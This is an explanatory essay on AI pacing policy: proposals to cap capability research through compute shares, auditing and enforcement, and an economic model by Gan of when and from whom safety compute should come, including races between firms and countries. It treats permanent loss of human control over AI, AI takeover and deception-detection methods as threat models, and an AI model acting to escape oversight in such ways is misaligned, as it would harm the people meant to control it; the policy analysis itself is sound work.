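The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing with essentially no further preparation. A reader of its post disputed this. No existing statute mentions compute shares, and the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, exists to make factories produce more, not less. A new statute would need Congress, then an agency with money and staff, then one or two years of rule-making, and it might still fail in court. The reader expected this to take four to six years. If the process started in August 2026, it would finish between 2030 and 2032, when AI would probably have already passed the group's milestone.

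Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government had already restricted AI releases without a specific law. The government did delay some releases in 2026, but holding back one product is much simpler than auditing every company's chips for years. An emergency law would also work better if someone had drafted it beforehand. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests a different use of the Defense Production Act, in which companies could form a consortium with a narrow exemption from competition law and coordinate delays. This would deal with the antitrust problem that worried Cotra.

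Auditors need legal powers too. METR had employee-level access at Anthropic only because the company allowed it, and a company could withdraw such access if an audit threatened to limit its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of entry.

A government with these powers could misuse them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, especially if the government regulates badly. The AI Futures Project accepts that the risk ceiling is vulnerable, because officials could pressure assessors to fail a company they disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors were biased. Compute shares are harder to misuse because they apply equally to all leading companies and compliance is a simple comparison of percentages. The risk ceiling, the group's favourite rule, is therefore the easiest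 to abuse, which is a good reason to start with the cruder rules.

### What people would give up

Slower research would delay whatever benefits stronger AI would bring, such as new medicines. Kokotajlo replies that he wants superintelligence eventually, but not from a race in which people probably lose control of it. He also expects the world to change enormously even without superintelligence. In Plan A, AI matches top professionals in nearly every field by 2035, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Economists who expect AI to add little to growth would reject that forecast, but on their view the delay would also postpone smaller benefits.

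Compute shares have a more immediate advantage, since they would make far more of the existing AI available to customers. It is less clear whether customers would buy it all. Anthropic says demand has usually exceeded its supply, but a company that suddenly had to sell more than twice as much might have to cut its prices.

### The November version

By November 2026 the group had moved towards a simpler rule. Dean and Larsen propose capping capability research and leaving companies freer to divide the rest. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable, such as Plan A.

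The AI Futures Project has also gone back to classifying research. People and AI systems would sort each company's computing jobs, and jobs that improved both capability and safety would count towards the cap. Borderline cases are easier to decide under this rule than under a test of whether work is really safety research. But the rule also discourages safety research that happens to make models more capable, since that research would use up part of the cap. Publication has a smaller role. Perhaps every two weeks, a company would report how it had used its compute and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category. The reports would go first into the safety framework that California law requires, and later into financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

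Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent for capability research might really be using 21 percent, and by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb its research would go about 17 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow.

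## An economic model of who should pay for safety compute, and when

Under the AI Futures Project's compute shares, nearly all the compute for extra safety research would come from capability research, but a company could also take it from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to compare how much customers would lose under each option for the same gain in safety. Gan also uses the model to examine whether safety compute is worth more early or late in the period when AI does the research.

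The paper is a preprint from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output. Readers can verify some of the results by hand. Gan's best spending schedules come from a computer search, which may have missed better ones.

### How the model works

The model covers the transition period in the AI Futures Project's example. This period starts at the Automated Coder milestone and lasts 18 months at full speed. The company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

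Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at a speed of

φ(F) × √(xK)

where x is the share of compute for capability research, K is the company's total compute, and φ(F) is how good the current model is at research, which rises tenfold over the period. Better models and more chips both speed up progress, but four times as many chips only double the speed.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

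σ × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

where s is the safety share and σ is the productivity of safety research. Half of the learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no compute of its own. It might come from studying models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

The danger in any month is

λ = (h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a model of capability F for a month, and k(F) × speed is the danger of moving to stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Knowledge, S, reduces both in the same proportion, and adding 0.69 to S halves them. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is 1.39, the probability is 75 percent.

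### Two worked examples

Suppose the company halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. At any given date and capability, its speed falls to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its full speed. If total compute stayed constant, the 18 months would become 25.5. But the square root of total compute doubles every 12 months, so the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. The research done by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which is 1.83 at month 18, when the company would finish at full speed. To do the same research at the slower speed, the company needs this expression to be √2 times as large, or 2.59, which happens at month 22.1. The delay is therefore 4.1 months instead of 7.5.

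Suppose the company keeps its research share at 50 percent and doubles its safety share from 5 to 10 percent, taking the extra compute from customers. Monthly learning rises by only about a fifth, to ½ + ½√2 ≈ 1.21 times its usual rate. Over 18 months, that makes the final model about 27 percent less dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

### Assumed risks

Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project and treats it as the upper end of a range. Gan then repeats the calculations with 25 percent, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

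The model also needs a value for σ, which nobody has measured. To get one, Gan treats the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to cut the probability to 40 percent, as the group thinks the ceiling could. A year of safety research at the usual share would have to remove about 64 percent of all later danger. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well.

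Gan also assumes that, at full speed, the second half of the rise in capability takes place in the last three months and accounts for three quarters of the danger, and that the danger ends when the period does. The probabilities below follow from these assumptions and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Gan imagines a regulator who wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The value of services also grows with the square root of the compute used to provide them, so customers can give up more than a fifth of their compute and lose only 11.5 percent of the value. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises from 5 to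 14.8 percent. If the company keeps these shares throughout, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

From that starting point, another unit of safety compute reduces H by 25 percent more if it comes from capability research, because safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each stronger model arrives. But customers still lose, because they get better models later and may also wait longer for the chips that capability research no longer needs once the period ends.

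In Gan's model, which source is cheaper depends on whether customers can use those chips. If they can use them all, their share of compute jumps from 35 to 95 percent at the end of the period and the value of their services rises by 64 percent, so each month of delay forgoes a lot of value. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share returns only to 45 percent and the value rises by 13 percent, so delay forgoes little. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the period ends. The extra safety compute should come from customers' share if the figure is higher, and from capability research as well if it is lower.

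This threshold varies a great deal with Gan's assumptions. In the basic version, 5 percent of compute is reserved for safety, so customers can never have more than 95 percent. If the threshold is above 95 percent, safety compute should always come from capability research.

| Assumption | Threshold for customers' later share (%) |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 63.5 |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4 |
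| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6 |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1 |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute of its own | 116.0 |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2 |
| The value of services follows a fourth root | 239.9 |
| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9 |

The company's starting shares matter because, under the square root, trimming a large research budget sacrifices little. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, the extra safety compute should come from it, regardless of how much compute customers can use later. Anthropic's filing reports that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. However, not all of that 73 percent is capability research,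 so the research share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is close to the basic version of the model.

Evidence on prices also favours taking compute from capability research. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025) estimates that when prices fall, demand for language models rises only slightly more than in proportion. According to Gan, this implies that extra service loses its value to customers very quickly. If so, customers would gain little from a large supply of chips at the end of the period, but further cuts to their present supply would hurt them. However, the estimates are for the short run, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

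A regulator willing to impose larger losses on customers should also take more compute from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more as their share shrinks. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent, taking the next unit of safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the chips that the research would later free.

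### Why safety compute should come early

In the basic version, when the company spends its safety compute matters more than where the compute comes from. If the 11.5 percent limit on customers' losses still applies and capability research stays at 50 percent, the best two-stage plan gives safety about 26 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3, around month 12, and 5 percent after that. The probability of catastrophe is then 52 percent, compared with 58 percent if safety's share is constant.

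The best plan with twelve stages gives safety more than a third of compute at first, then reduces that share step by step to the 5 percent minimum around month 15. This plan lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger at full speed is lower. Allowing the company to cut capability research too improves the result by less than one percentage point, but it can improve the result by 8.5 points for a company that starts with 65 percent of its compute in capability research.

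Safety therefore gets its smallest share in the last three months, even though most of the danger arises then. Safety knowledge protects only against danger still to come, so knowledge gained in the last week helps very little. Customers also lose less when compute is taken from them early, while models are weak and chips are few. The number of safety chips falls much less than the share does, because total compute has grown almost sixfold by month 15, and 5 percent of it is nearly a third of the original total.

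"Early" here means just after the Automated Coder milestone, which is roughly when Cotra's window would open. The result supports a large shift to safety at that point instead of a gradual rise during the window. It doesn't cover how much to spend before then, which Ord and Cook studied.

### If AI makes safety research more productive

Anyone who wants to shift late expects AI to be much better at safety research by then. The basic version leaves this out by keeping σ constant. When Gan lets σ rise, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should increase over time only while

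growth rate of σ > λ/A + 5.5% a month + half the growth rate of service quality

where A is all the danger still ahead. The term λ/A is the share of that danger that passes each month, which later knowledge comes too late to reduce. The other two terms appear because customers lose more from the same cut later, when there are more chips and better models.

For the condition to hold at any date, σ has to rise more than 3.2-fold over the period, so the threefold rise that Gan tests never satisfies it. This minimum leaves out the first two terms on the right. If capability and danger rise as they do at full speed, σ would have to rise about sixteenfold, by a rough calculation. The tenfold rise that Gan assumes for capability research would not be enough, nor would the rise of about 3.3-fold in Greenblatt's optimistic case, in which researchers go from three times their normal productivity to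 ten.

But the sixteenfold figure depends on a questionable assumption. In the basic version, safety learning depends on the share of compute, so the company learns no more per month from 5 percent at the end of the period than at the start, although 5 percent is by then eight times as many chips. If the part of learning that uses compute instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, as capability research does, the growth of compute would no longer favour early spending. By the same rough calculation, a tenfold rise in σ would then be enough to make safety's share grow relative to customers' for about the first year. Someone who expects AI to speed up safety research as much as capability research can therefore reject Gan's schedule by rejecting this one assumption.

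Early knowledge may also go out of date, for example if a method for detecting deception in one model fails on its successors. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), tests this. In it, the company pauses capability research for 12 months, moves its compute to safety, and then continues along the original path. The table shows the best month to start the pause and how much the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent.

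| Rise in σ over the period | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at once (points) | Fall if it starts in the best month (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Threefold | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| None | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Threefold | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

On its own, a threefold rise in productivity does not make waiting worthwhile, and losing half of early knowledge barely does. Together they move the best start to month 9.2. Even then, pausing at once leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 27 percent for pausing in the best month. Waiting too long is a much worse mistake. In the basic version, a pause that starts after about month 17 increases the total danger, because the company spends a year with a very dangerous model and has little later danger left to prevent. A company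 unsure of the best month should therefore err on the side of starting early, at least if it can tell when the period has begun.

### Why growth models favour later safety

Some earlier economic models reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. As Gan explains, both find that society should move resources towards safety as it gets richer, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. A richer society then loses less by giving up some consumption to spend more on safety.

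Gan's schedule runs the other way partly because the regulator's limit gives a lost unit of service value the same weight at every date, no matter how well served customers already are. Another reason is that the danger ends after 18 months, so there is less and less left to protect against. A growing economy that faced danger indefinitely would have more reason to keep building up its defences. Equal weighting is easier to defend over 18 months than over a century, but if AI multiplied customers' services many times within those months, a lost unit could come to matter less to them.

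In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones also considers how much to spend in total. On the last page, he asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. This tax would fall on both of Gan's sources, since capability research and serving customers use the same chips.

### When slowing down adds danger

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also leaves people living longer with each dangerous model. The first effect is larger in the basic version because Gan assumes safety research is productive. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, taking compute from customers would reduce the danger more than taking the same amount from capability research.

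Slowing down could make catastrophe more likely if safety research achieved nothing. Gan tests a rule like the AI Futures Project's compute shares, with 25 percent of compute for safety and 7.7 percent for capability research, which lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. With no safety learning, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, makes the general point. By Gan's account, it shows that faster technological development can lower total risk when stopping is not safe. A world that stops at a dangerous stage still faces the dangers of that stage.

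An early pause is an exception in Gan's model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. The company spends the extra year with a fairly safe model while its compute keeps growing, then passes through the dangerous stages faster. Many people fear this kind of rapid catch-up, and Gan's result assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the monthly danger from moving to stronger models. If the danger grew faster than that, catching up could cancel the benefit.

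### Rivals

The main model contains only one company, and the 12-month deadline stands in for a rival that never responds to what the company does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) models several firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports their finding that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

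That companion paper adds competition to Gan's model. Three companies race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each company gets the full benefit of getting ahead but considers only its own share of the losses its speed may cause. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research share, chosen in their joint interest, they would finish in 69 months with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

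These figures exaggerate how much the model explains, because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing companies would put half of their compute into capability research. But the comparison of policies is still useful. Requiring all three companies to use 25 percent of their compute for safety, while leaving them free to race, lowers the probability only to 54 percent. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. In a race, who pays for safety compute therefore matters less than whether a common rule limits capability research.

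The choice of rule also depends on foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country whose AI is six months behind the leader's and that keeps racing. In this model, two of the AI Futures Project's options, capping risk and restricting AI research to older models, lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the danger worldwide, because they slow the leader late in the period, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project saw the early delay they cause as a weakness, but it may be safer against a rival that does not slow down.

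An agreement between the two countries would avoid that problem, but it gets harder to maintain as both build more chips. A country that secretly resumed research after two years would have more chips than one that did so after two months, so it would take less time to reach the frontier and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, inspections cheap enough to be worth having can support a pause for about 19 months. If they cost half as much, they can support it for about 32 months. The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years.

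### Enforcement and other defences

In the main model, the company obeys the regulator and everyone can see how it uses its compute. Gan separately tests what happens when safety research also advances capability. If each unit of safety compute speeds up capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute, fixing the share in advance can make the probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be under the share an informed regulator would choose. This figure applies to the 11.5 percent limit when customers can use all the freed chips.

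Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research matters far less. In the ten versions of the model where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed share is always within 0.3 points of the best constant share. A regulator could therefore set a reasonable share without being able to measure how well safety research works. It would be more useful to know how much of that research also improves capability, and the AI Futures Project's publication rule and outside auditors could help reveal this.

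The only catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the only defence is safety knowledge. This knowledge protects people as soon as the company has it, whereas patches and respirators need lead time. A regulator could not use Gan's shares to work out how much of the budget to spend on cyberdefence or biodefence.
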